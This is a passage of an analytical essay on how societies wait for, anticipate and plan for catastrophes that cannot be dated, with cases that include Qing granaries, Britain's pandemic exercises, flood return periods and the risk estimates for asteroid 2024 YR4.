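All of these limits concern emergencies that have a beginning, but some of the worst harm has none. Dumouchel notes that road accidents kill about 30,000 people a year in the European Union, more than the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, yet almost nobody calls them a catastrophe. Everybody would call them one if all 30,000 people died in the same week.

His best example is the decline of small Japanese towns. Many grew quickly in the 1950s and early 1960s and built roads, schools and hospitals for a larger future. From the late 1960s young people left for the cities, and few came back. The older residents who remain often feel that a catastrophe has happened, but they disagree about when. Some date it to the closure of the local school. Each departure was a reasonable decision by one person or family, and there was no particular day when a mayor could have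 declared an emergency.

In *Must disasters be rapidly occurring*, Hsu (2019) argues for a typology of disasters that includes slow ones. A wider definition would help with recognition, so that a shrinking town might qualify for aid, but it would not supply the deadline that the emergency mode depends on. When harm builds up over 40 years, waiting another month always looks harmless, and officials can defend each delay.

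A government can still declare an emergency over a slow harm to attract attention, as many have done over climate change. It then has to decide what the declaration permits and when it will end. If there is no earlier state to return to, exceptional powers would have to last for decades and would become the normal way of governing.

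## What do societies do when they expect a catastrophe but cannot date it?

People who live with a recurring danger often know that it will return but not when. They can't treat every day as an emergency, and they may have no records from which to work out a date, but they can organise their waiting. Somebody has the job of watching, somebody pays for stored supplies, and rules or customs keep both going through the quiet years. This mode of response is expectation. The term is used here more narrowly than in Koselleck's "horizon of expectation", and it excludes the hopeful waiting that promises about technology encourage.

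In *Anticipation*, a short essay on climate change, the anthropologist Joseph Masco distinguishes waiting from anticipating. Someone who waits attends to a single known condition, while someone who anticipates forecasts an outcome that may still change. For example, a family is waiting if it keeps a month's rice because there is always another famine. It is anticipation when an official notices that farmers have switched to a single crop and enlarges the stores because the next famine could be worse than the last.

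Masco's main example is harder to classify. For years scientists measured a crack in the Larsen C ice shelf in Antarctica. In December 2016 they announced that it had grown by more than eleven miles in a few weeks, and about seven months later an iceberg broke away. Masco treats public interest in the crack as anticipation, because it led people to imagine a pole with far less ice. But nobody could stop the break, and little except its date was in doubt, so by his definition most people following the news were waiting. They were also only watching, and anticipation as a mode requires people to act on the signs.

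### What to conclude when nothing happens

In his sociology of law, Luhmann distinguishes cognitive expectations, which people revise when events disappoint them, from normative expectations, which people keep while blaming whoever disappointed them. A commuter whose train is late every Monday comes to expect a late train on Mondays. A shopkeeper whose window is smashed calls the police and still expects people not to smash windows.

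Suppose that elders in the town below the volcano have been warning of an eruption for 40 years. A listener who treats the warning cognitively should revise it, but the size of the revision depends on what the elders claimed. If the yearly chance of an eruption is 0.2 percent, 40 quiet years are very likely. If it is 5 percent, they are not:

0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92  0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The quiet years therefore count against the higher figure by a factor of about seven, but barely count against the lower one. They fall far short of showing that the volcano is dead.

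People can sensibly hold the expectation that the town will stay ready normatively, because a council that stops paying the lookout breaks a rule, whereas a volcano that stays quiet does not. Problems arise when people also hold the expectation of the eruption itself normatively, so that doubting it becomes disloyal. Steve Rayner, in *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, argues that prophecies of doom typically carry a strong moral demand, either to reform and avert the disaster or to build a better order after it, and that the same is true of modern warnings said to have scientific support. Believers may then defend a warning even as the evidence for it weakens, because they care about the demand. This is a reason to check such warnings carefully, though an accurate forecast can also come with a moral demand.

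### Grain for the next famine

In eighteenth-century China, officials knew that harvests would fail again but not in which year or county. The Qing dynasty prepared by maintaining a network of public granaries, whose history Pierre-Étienne Will and R. Bin Wong tell in *Nourish the People* (1991). The main ones, called ever-normal granaries, stood in the county seats under the local magistrate. Smaller community and charity granaries supplemented them in villages and market towns.

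Magistrates bought grain after the autumn harvest, when it was cheap, and also received it from men buying academic titles. In spring, when last year's grain was running out and prices rose, they sold part of the stock, usually below the market price, and used the money to restock in autumn. The standard rule was to keep seven-tenths and sell three-tenths each year, though officials in damp regions could sell more. If they sold the oldest grain first, none of it was stored for much more than three years. Magistrates also lent grain in spring, to be repaid after the harvest. In a bad year they sold more, and in a disaster they surveyed households and gave grain away.

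In 1748 the court set the target for the ever-normal granaries at about 33.8 million shi, a shi being roughly 100 litres. The earlier target had been 48 million, but many officials blamed state buying for rising prices. China had perhaps 180 million people at the time. An adult's relief ration was 0.005 shi of husked grain a day, and husking roughly halves the volume, so if the stock was mostly unhusked, full granaries could have fed everyone at the adult ration for

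(33.8 million × 0.5) ÷ (180 million × 0.005) ≈ 19 days

The same grain could have fed a tenth of the population for about six months. The system therefore relied on harvests not failing everywhere at once and on moving grain between regions. Will's earlier book describes a drought around Beijing in 1743 and 1744, when officials supported roughly two million people for about eight months, largely with grain from outside the area.

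Buying the grain back was the hardest part, because the money from the spring sale did not cover the purchase if the autumn price was too high. Some magistrates kept silver instead of grain, and some reported grain that wasn't there. Others avoided selling because they were liable for any shortfall, and the grain rotted. From the 1790s the state also had less money and attention for the granaries, and armies fighting the White Lotus rebellion drew on the stores. The civil wars of the mid-nineteenth century did further damage. When drought struck northern China between 1876 and 1879, an estimated 9 to 13 million people died, and many granaries had little to release.

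People in the 1870s still expected famine, but officials had long since lost the means to act on that expectation. This was partly due to neglect, but the population had also roughly doubled since 1748, so even full granaries would have covered a much smaller share of people's needs.

### Waiting for the next influenza

Famines came often enough for Qing officials to practise on small ones. Influenza pandemics are rarer, and the people preparing for them tend to picture one overwhelming event. In *The Pandemic Perhaps* (2015), the anthropologist Carlo Caduff describes how American influenza researchers and health officials waited for a pandemic in the 2000s. They feared a successor to the influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people. The leading candidate was the bird virus H5N1, which had infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six of them.

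Experts commonly said that the next pandemic was a matter of when, not if. Caduff analyses such statements as prophecy, though not as irrational. Experts have good grounds for them but cannot prove them in advance, so anyone who acts on them needs some faith as well as reason. Because the predicted pandemic has no date, a year without one doesn't disprove the claim and is treated as a postponement.

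Influenza experts continued to expect a pandemic after a very public false alarm in 1976. That year, a virus that scientists linked to the 1918 strain killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey. The United States government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came, and officials stopped the campaign after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Critics have cited the episode as an overreaction ever since.

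In 2009, while experts were watching birds in Asia for H5N1 influenza, a pandemic began in North America with H1N1, an influenza virus derived from pigs. It was milder than they had feared, and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the threat. Many planners treated it as a rehearsal for the severe pandemic they still expected. The next pandemic, in 2020, was severe, but a coronavirus caused it, not influenza.

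Caduff explains well how the waiting sustains itself, but he is less helpful on whether the experts were right to wait. The word "prophecy" can make their case look weaker than it was, since the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 gave them some evidence, though not much. Their larger mistake was to treat one vivid scenario as the whole danger. Their plans for vaccines and antiviral drugs suited influenza and did little against a coronavirus, while masks and spare hospital beds would have been useful against either.

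### The flood people remember

Floodplain residents can also fix on a single picture of a flood, usually the worst one they have lived through. Between 2000 and 2005, the anthropologist Daniel de Vries studied four flood-prone neighbourhoods in California, Louisiana, North Carolina and Georgia, using local archives and 75 interviews that averaged about two hours. In *Surprise ecologies* (2019), he reports that people compared each new flood and each warning with a shared "baseline" flood.

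Older people around New Orleans judged hurricanes by Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Many had survived it at home, so they stayed at home for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. People in Kinston, North Carolina, judged floods by Hurricane Hazel in the mid-1950s. When Hurricane Fran flooded the town in 1996, residents called the flood abnormal and blamed the managers of a dam upstream. They had some reason to, but decades of building upstream had also increased the runoff, so Hazel was no longer a good guide to how high the river could rise. Officials took Fran as a serious warning, but residents mostly thought it was a fluke and were unprepared for Hurricane Floyd three years later.

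Communities also lose their memory of floods when the residents who remember them move away. In Felton Grove, California, homes changed hands about a third more often than homes outside the floodplain. The government raised some houses above flood level, but elderly residents, who remembered the most, left because of the new stairs. Institutions also lose knowledge of past floods. Savannah's archives have no flood data for 1928 to 1955, and the city's engineers were using a database that covered only 20 years, although the city was founded in 1733.

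Savannah's residents had also heard that they had lived through three "100-year" rainfalls, in 1994, 1996 and 1999. People often assume that such a storm earns them a century of peace, when the term means a 1 percent chance every year. De Vries presents this mainly as a public misunderstanding, but he grants that the residents' suspicion of the engineers was partly justified. The arithmetic is on their side. If each year's chance really were 1 percent and the years were independent, the chance of three such years in six would be

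20 × 0.01³ × 0.99³ ≈ 0.00002

or about 1 in 50,000. It is more likely that the estimate was out of date, or that officials were combining measurements from different places.

De Vries chose neighbourhoods where a flood had already surprised people, so he cannot say how often memory protects a town. Even within his cases, memory had opposite effects. Elderly residents of Kinston understood the danger and were the most willing to trust the city's offer to buy their homes, while elderly residents of New Orleans stayed in the path of Katrina. Someone who sat out a flood safely at home remembers both the flood and that the house was safe.

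### When the date passes

The best-known study of a failed expectation is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, all posing as believers. According to the book, the group largely avoided publicity until the saucers failed to arrive. Martin then said she had received a message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light, and members began telephoning newspapers.

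The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their actions. Believers who have given up jobs and friends for a prophecy can ease this discomfort by reinterpreting the prophecy and persuading others to believe it. Dawson (1999) repeats the standard account, in which a faithful core persisted and tried harder to convince others.

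Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes almost all of this on the basis of Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box. The group had sought converts well before the date. It had published its warning in a magazine, planned a book and tried hard to persuade visiting teenagers. On Christmas Day an observer saw no sign of recruitment, and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered seriously. Members revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first explanation, left the house, then returned and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message that became famous only after he said this. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

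Kelly's evidence of interference is very strong, but some of his other conclusions go too far. He concedes that belief lasted for several days after the failure. He argues that approaching the press did not really increase the group's recruiting because it had recruited before, but a group that already recruits can start recruiting harder. He also treats a suggestion by Charles Laughead, a leading follower, that perhaps their spirits had been lifted as backtracking, though it could equally be the kind of reinterpretation the psychologists predicted. The historian Aaron Gulyas, in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly answers that such beliefs were common in their circles and did not depend on the flood.

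The interference makes the case weaker evidence for both sides. According to The Debrief, researchers and paid observers made up about a third of the group, so nobody can tell what the believers would have done if left alone.

QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted column by defenders of cognitive dissonance theory, points to thousands of later experiments as further support. In one from 1975, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then expressed stronger belief in his divinity. A 2024 replication across many laboratories had mixed results. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, as predicted, but those given more choice about writing it did not move further. Its defenders reply in the column that the "low choice" group also felt fairly free, but researchers still disagree about this.

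The claim that prophetic groups usually survive a failed prophecy has held up less well. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that most often the group ends, and that scholars missed this because surviving groups are easier to find. Groups that based their prophecy on scripture did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations. The evidence still supports a more modest claim, that some committed people explain a failure away, at least for a time, and a few movements outlive one. Martin's group is not good evidence that failure makes believers recruit harder.

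The psychologists' theory applied only to beliefs specific enough for events to refute, such as the belief that a flood would come on 21 December. Vaguer expectations, such as "there will be another flood", fade over decades rather than collapsing in a single morning, and people may never notice that they have gone.

### Cheap readiness and how it decays

Expectation takes few resources, as in the town below the volcano, and does not require people to agree about probabilities. Stores of food and water are useful in many disasters, including some that nobody expected. Customs can also keep people prepared for generations, although they sometimes fail. De Vries notes that before the 2011 tsunami, people in Japan had largely ignored the old stones that commemorate earlier ones.

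Fatalism is a common weakness, since people who are certain that a disaster will come may conclude that nothing they do matters. Sometimes this is true of their own situation. Annist, Plaan and colleagues, in *Jeopardised futures*, use the term "stuckness" for waiting when circumstances leave people few ways to act on the future. A family that cannot afford to leave a floodplain needs money or a refuge more than another warning.

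People also grow tired of a distant danger when they face nearer ones. Plaan worked with crab fishers in Newfoundland, who shrugged when he asked about climate change. The skipper was worried about filling his quota, his son about a loan, and his cousin about whether his body would last another season. They all knew that the sea was changing but had little attention left for the cause.

Reserves decay even when people still believe in the danger. In 2006 California, worried about bird flu, invested in three 200-bed mobile hospitals and large stocks of masks and ventilators. Cutting the programme in 2011 looked sensible until Covid arrived, because it saved the state about $5.8 million a year, according to a 2020 report in the Los Angeles Times.

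If a disaster comes once in 50 years on average and masks last five years, a government will buy about ten lots of masks for each one it uses, and a finance ministry could cancel the programme at every purchase. The Qing state addressed this problem by also using its reserve in ordinary years. Hospitals could do the same with masks by drawing their daily supply from the oldest stock and replacing what they take. This approach would not work for a mobile hospital, which has no everyday use, so somebody has to keep paying for it while it stands empty.

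## How does anticipation act on a future that cannot be calculated?

California bought its mobile hospitals for a danger that officials could picture fairly well. Anticipation also deals with dangers that may take an unprecedented form and whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Officials still have to decide what to build, ban or rehearse, so they need a way to make such a future definite enough to act on.

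In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson examines how Western democracies deal with terrorism, epidemics and climate change. He divides anticipation into three parts, which he calls styles, practices and logics. A style is a way of talking about what the future in general is like. A practice presents a particular future in a form people can examine, such as a graph, a story or a rehearsal. A logic justifies acting on that future now.

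Anderson describes two older styles of thinking about the future. In one, people relied on good judgement to withstand bad fortune, and in the other they worked out probabilities from past events. These are now supplemented by a third style, which he calls "premediation", in which the future is treated as a surprise. Officials who think this way can't settle on a single prediction or rely on how often events happened in the past, so they collect many possible futures, including improbable ones, and keep looking for any they have missed.

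### Calculating, imagining and performing

Calculation can help even when nobody knows the odds. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers, built a model that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics. They differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when the outbreak starts, and what people do to stop it. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 100 of the 2,000 would fill every intensive care bed in a country, and that all 2,000 are equally likely once a pandemic begins. The yearly chance of running out of beds is then

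yearly chance of a pandemic × 100/2,000

This comes to 0.15 percent if the yearly chance of a pandemic is 3 percent, and 0.05 percent if it is 1 percent. An insurer needs this number to set a premium, so it relies on prediction. A hospital planner doesn't need it and can ask what the 100 bad cases have in common, such as long stays on ventilators. Only the planner is practising anticipation as a mode, although Anderson's "anticipatory action" covers both.

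Anticipation can work through imagination, which produces stories and pictures instead of numbers. The British government's Foresight programme wrote four scenarios about transport and other infrastructure in a changed climate. One of them, "tribal trading", begins after a series of extreme weather events and describes empty cities and clustered rural communities. It came with an artist's impression, a timeline from 2005 to 2055 and short stories about people living in that world. In its report, the programme sensibly warned readers not to treat any one scenario as a forecast, but people remember a vivid story more easily than the caution attached to it.

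In a performance, people act out the future. In June 2001, twelve former senior American officials played the National Security Council in an exercise called Dark Winter, in which terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three cities. Five journalists took part in a mock press conference. Anderson, following Lakoff, argues that the exercise created a sense of urgency and showed participants at first hand how badly prepared the country was, which they later told Congress.

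That urgency depended partly on the script, so the players' horror is not evidence of how fast smallpox spreads. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a rate that some smallpox specialists thought too high. At that rate, one case leads to 10³ = 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 4³ = 64 if each person infects four.

### Precaution, preemption and preparedness

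Precaution means acting on an identified threat while scientists are still unsure about it, before any damage becomes irreversible. Scholars often trace the idea to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of taking care before acting. The European Union's restrictions on neonicotinoid insecticides are a clear example. In 2013 the EU banned three of them on crops that attract bees, while scientists still disagreed about the harm to colonies in the field, and in 2018 it extended the ban to all outdoor crops. Anderson's example is carbon offsets, which let a polluter pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, but these fit less well because the polluter goes on polluting.

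The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle would forbid every course of action, because restrictions carry risks too. For example, farmers who can no longer use one insecticide may switch to a worse one. Supporters can answer that a restriction only has to be in proportion to the possible harm. But judging proportion requires some idea of how likely the harm is, and the principle was supposed to work without one. A rough comparison is sometimes enough, for instance when a government could easily lift a ban that might prevent an irreversible loss, such as the extinction of a species.

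Preemption starts earlier, before anyone can identify a definite threat. The United States' National Security Strategy of 2002 called for action against threats that were still forming, and the invasion of Iraq followed in 2003. Anderson argues that precaution halts a process, whereas preemption starts new ones. The war produced new enemies and new business for private security firms. He also classes the creation of new viruses for disease control as preemption, and researchers who do this might cause the harm they fear.

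The main criticism of preemption is that nobody can check a threat that has not yet formed. Inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq after the invasion, but a defender of the war could still say Iraq would have built them later. Anderson writes that the unintended effects of preemption count as neither failures nor successes, because its logic rules out inaction. This describes the reasoning well, but voters can reject that reasoning and ask whether the threat their government named existed.

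Preparedness assumes that the event may happen whatever anyone does, and tries to limit the damage. Anderson's example is Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004. Under this approach, cities planned rest centres and evacuation points, and businesses kept back-up communications in anonymous industrial units. Much of this is useful after a flood, a bomb or a power cut, so planners don't need to know which will come. Some writers, notably the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, would put more effort into coping and less into foresight. Critics reply that planners who concentrate on coping may stop asking what they could prevent.

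### From script to lessons

Organisers of a scenario exercise first decide what to test, such as whether hospitals could isolate 50 patients. They write a story that raises the problem, choose where in it play will begin, and prepare messages, called injects, for controllers to pass to the players at set times. An inject might be a laboratory result, a mock news report or a call from an angry mayor. The players, many of whom do the same job in real life, respond with the plans and powers they actually have. Observers note where decisions stall. At a debriefing everyone discusses what went wrong, and the organisers then write a report that should assign each correction to a named person with a deadline. Players may have learned something by then, but the system does not improve until those people make the corrections.

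In her 2016 article *Practicing Uncertainty*, the anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash describes Israel's national "Turning Point" exercises. In her account, the scenario was a starting point for incidents, not a forecast of the next war, and participants' decisions created problems that the script had not contained. She concludes that a good exercise keeps the future uncertain and gives people practice in dealing with that uncertainty. Her fieldwork explains how exercises can avoid rehearsing a single story, but it doesn't establish that the participants would do better in a real attack.

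British exercises before Covid had narrower scripts. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examines several, including Exercise Alice, held in February 2016. It imagined an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. In the scenario, three patients became 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed quarantine in hotels, and the exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a briefing on South Korea's response. Nobody was assigned the actions, and the health department never produced the briefing.

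Exercise Cygnus, in October, was much larger, with more than 950 people from the British governments, the health services, local bodies and six prisons taking part over three days. The script began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. Its report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. For example, hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a lot of support to take them.

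In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed Cygnus, but nobody mentioned its central conclusion. The committee agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to slow a virus and should plan for different kinds of pandemic. It never met again, and a new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left both tasks out of its work plan. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

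Few of the people who would have had to carry out the plans learned of the findings from Cygnus. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils and emergency services, had taken part. The Local Government Association obtained the report in 2020, through another organisation's legal action.

Cygnus exposed weaknesses in hospitals and social care, but it started in week seven of an imagined pandemic, so players could not practise stopping the virus. Alice did cover how to stop a virus, but only in a small outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

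### The plan that Britain abandoned

Covid tested these plans less than four years later. Britain's only national strategy for a pandemic dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 percent of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, this gives

67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

By June 2023, official figures put deaths involving Covid in Britain at more than 225,000. Lockdowns and vaccines kept that number down, but the planners had clearly imagined a large enough disaster.

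The planners' larger mistake, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, was to treat pandemic deaths as largely unavoidable. The strategy said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, and it did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough to shrink the outbreak. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a worse error than preparing for influenza. Critics of preparedness would expect such an error, since the planners had concentrated on managing deaths.

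The Inquiry found three other major flaws. Officials had planned in detail for only one disease, though they described the strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They had not worked out which responses would be proportionate to milder or more severe outbreaks. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic, and Covid eventually cost the government an estimated £376 billion or more. When Covid arrived, ministers effectively abandoned the strategy and improvised. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to begin a lockdown.

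Britain had methods for stopping an outbreak, but only on a tiny scale. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the health service set up four centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total, and a small system for tracing contacts. Officials kept this programme separate from pandemic planning. South Korea, by contrast, used its experience of MERS to build a network of laboratories and extra isolation beds, and quickly identified infected people in January 2020.

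An inquiry has the advantage of hindsight. It was reasonable to assume that containment would fail against influenza, which spreads quickly, but a mistake to assume the same of every respiratory virus, since SARS, a coronavirus that appeared in 2002, had stopped after about 8,100 recorded cases. Comparisons with East Asia are imperfect, because Taiwan is an island and many people there remembered SARS. Even so, the neglected work from Alice would have cost little, and the health department acknowledged in 2020 that studying Asian responses earlier might have helped it start building testing systems sooner.

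Anderson argues that the important questions about anticipation are whose lives it protects and whose it abandons. The Inquiry has some evidence on this from two experts on health inequality, who read the material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people, although earlier pandemics had hit them hardest.

### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, shortly before Covid appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their capacity to deal with outbreaks, and the average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while New Zealand came 35th with 54.0. In the first two years of the pandemic, the United States and Britain both had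 far more deaths per head than New Zealand.

Early comparisons across many countries looked just as bad for the index. In 2020 Tess Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had recorded a heavier burden of Covid. Much of this was probably an artefact. Countries with good laboratories find more cases and record more deaths. Rich countries also tend to score well, but they have older populations, and their busy airports brought the virus to many of them early.

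Later studies tried to adjust for these differences. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, writing in *The Lancet* in 2022, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. Age structure accounted for about 47 percent of the variation in the share of infected people who died. After the researchers standardised that share and infection rates, preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either. Higher trust between people was associated with fewer infections. If the link was causal, raising trust everywhere to at least the Danish level would have reduced infections by about 40 percent. Causation is far from certain, because societies with high trust differ from others in many ways.

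Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number from any cause, and calculated for each country

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected from its age structure

The expected deaths come from applying a reference country's death rates to each age group. After adjustment for income, countries with higher index scores had lower ratios (coefficient −0.21, 95 percent range −0.35 to −0.08). Using excess deaths avoids some of the problem of poor reporting, but many countries don't register all deaths, so modellers must estimate the rest. The team did not find the same result when it used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Several members of the team had also worked on the index.

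These studies give no reliable evidence that the scores predicted outcomes, but that doesn't mean preparation is useless. The index mainly measured what countries had, such as laboratories, which save lives only if leaders use them in time. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry makes a similar point about Britain's high ranking. Britain's only account of what it was prepared for was its 2011 strategy.

### Exercise Pegasus

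Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months. She also wanted planners to consider a wider range of scenarios and wanted outside "red teams" to challenge official advice. The UK government said it broadly agreed with her recommendations.

Its first large test was Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025), from a website that reproduces parliamentary records, describes plans for the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Exercises on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October would cover the emergence of a disease and attempts to contain it and limit its effects. Starting with the disease's emergence corrected an obvious defect of Cygnus. The organisers again used a single disease, though ministers argued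 in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons would apply to others. The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

The UK government has not yet published the full findings. Its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which replaced the 2011 document in March, draws on early results and says a full report will follow in winter 2026. That is about a year after the last of the three exercise days, though the recovery phase makes it less clear when Hallett's three months should begin.

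The early public results contain little detail. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026), the government will use them to strengthen coordination between departments, partly by reviewing and exercising plans regularly. This suggests that coordination was a weakness, but not how serious it was. The new strategy aims to improve capabilities in England by 2030, and the UK government states that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. In *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, Marsh told the board of NHS England that the health department was already working on a separate response plan before Pegasus.

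### A duty without an end

Exercises, reviews and action plans repeated every three years could continue forever. In a 2009 article, *Anticipation*, Vincanne Adams, Michelle Murphy and Adele Clarke argue that anticipation has become a similarly endless moral demand. Responsible people and governments must keep imagining what could go wrong and act on it now, but because the future remains uncertain, they can never say that they have done enough. For example, a healthy person who learns of an inherited risk of cancer may face years of tests, each of which can lead to another, without ever being ill.

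Anderson comes close to the same conclusion about governments. Officials who believe that disasters are always developing somewhere in ordinary life will still see a need for vigilance after dealing with one threat. But he warns against "facile denunciation" of all action taken on behalf of the future, since people can have good reasons to protect what they value.

A practical reply to Adams and her colleagues is that many useful duties never end. Engineers have to keep inspecting bridges, but few people think this oppressive, because the engineers follow a schedule and know when they have done enough for now. Patrick Vallance, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, suggested to the Inquiry that critical plans should carry an expiry date, after which officials would have to review them thoroughly. Humanitarian agencies that release aid when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold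 also know in advance when they must act. In Britain before 2020, endless vigilance was less of a problem than a board that had stopped meeting.

These limits help officials more than patients, who cannot set a date to stop worrying. They also apply to one plan at a time, while critics can always name another danger that needs a plan. A ministry with a list of 50 dangers and money for five exercises has to choose among them. It will probably want to know which dangers are most likely, even though it turned to anticipation because nobody could calculate that.

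## When can catastrophes be predicted well enough to plan on?

The ministry can calculate the odds of some of the dangers on its list. River floods are the standard case, because rivers flood often and gauges have measured many of them for decades. Hydrologists take the highest flow in each year of the record and estimate how often the river will exceed a given level. The 100-year flood has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. According to the United States Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, it seemed a fair compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

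The chance of at least one flood in n years comes from the same calculation as the volcano's 30-year risk. If T is the return period in years, it is

1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

A house at the edge of the 100-year flood zone has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, so the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or about one in four. Over a century the chance is 63 percent rather than 100, because some centuries have several such floods and others have none. A council can weigh these figures against the cost of a flood wall, and Dutch engineers have used a related calculation to set the height of dikes.

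The formula is correct only if every year has the same chance of a flood, whatever happened the year before. USGS's *Floods*, a guide for the public, lists this independence as an assumption. The estimate of T must also be accurate and remain so over time. If new buildings and car parks upstream have doubled the yearly chance to 2 percent, the family's 30-year figure rises to 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45. This change would be slow to show up in the gauge record. Thirty years without a large flood are only about 1.4 times as likely at the old rate (74 percent) as at the new one (55 percent), so they would be weak evidence against the doubling.

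Sornette (2025) argues in *Mastering Uncertainty* that the rules of most systems people care about change over time. He recommends that forecasters look for signs of instability, as a doctor looks for symptoms, instead of trying to predict the day of a crisis. As a sudden shift approaches, he writes, ecosystems and economies recover more slowly from small shocks and fluctuate more widely. He says his own group gave warnings before the American housing peak of 2006 and large falls in Chinese share prices. Sornette selected these successes himself, and a planner would also need to know how often the same signs appeared without a crisis following.

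### An asteroid that might have hit

Astronomers have an advantage over hydrologists because they can track the particular object that may do the harm. In the last days of 2024 they discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that had some chance of striking Earth in December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with its energy.

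The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1 percent in January 2025, peaked at 3.1 percent (1 in 32) in February, and then fell to almost zero. *2024 YR4* (2026), which reports a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, mainly credits the James Webb Space Telescope's tracking between March and May with finally ruling out an impact.

A figure that triples and then vanishes looks like a blunder, but a sound estimate often behaves this way. Imagine that astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is 1 percent. Better observations then shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth still lies on it, the chance becomes

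12,700 ÷ 410,000 ≈ 3.1 percent

Earth had only about a one-in-three chance of still lying on the shorter line, and otherwise the figure would have dropped to zero. One-third of 3.1 percent is about 1 percent, so the original estimate already allowed for both outcomes. The rise gave no reason to expect a further rise, though people who followed it in the news could easily take it for a trend.

An earlier asteroid, Apophis, followed the same pattern. In late 2004 its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2029 reached almost 3 percent, but further observations ruled out an impact. If both asteroids' peak figures were accurate, the chance that neither would hit was about 94 percent (0.97 × 0.97), so the two misses are not evidence that astronomers exaggerate the risk.

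Earth was safe from asteroid 2024 YR4, but the Moon was still a possible target. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) put the chance of a lunar impact at about 4.3 percent and estimated that it would leave a crater about a kilometre wide. Some astronomers thought useful observations would have to wait until 2028, which would be too late to prepare a mission to deflect the asteroid. The Webb telescope observed it sooner, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) showed that it would not hit the Moon in 2032.

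In February 2025, a 3 percent chance of an asteroid impact was good enough to plan on because the possible impact was almost eight years away and everyone expected the estimate to improve. The sensible response was to book telescope time, which costs much less than deflecting an asteroid or evacuating a region.

### An earthquake that came late

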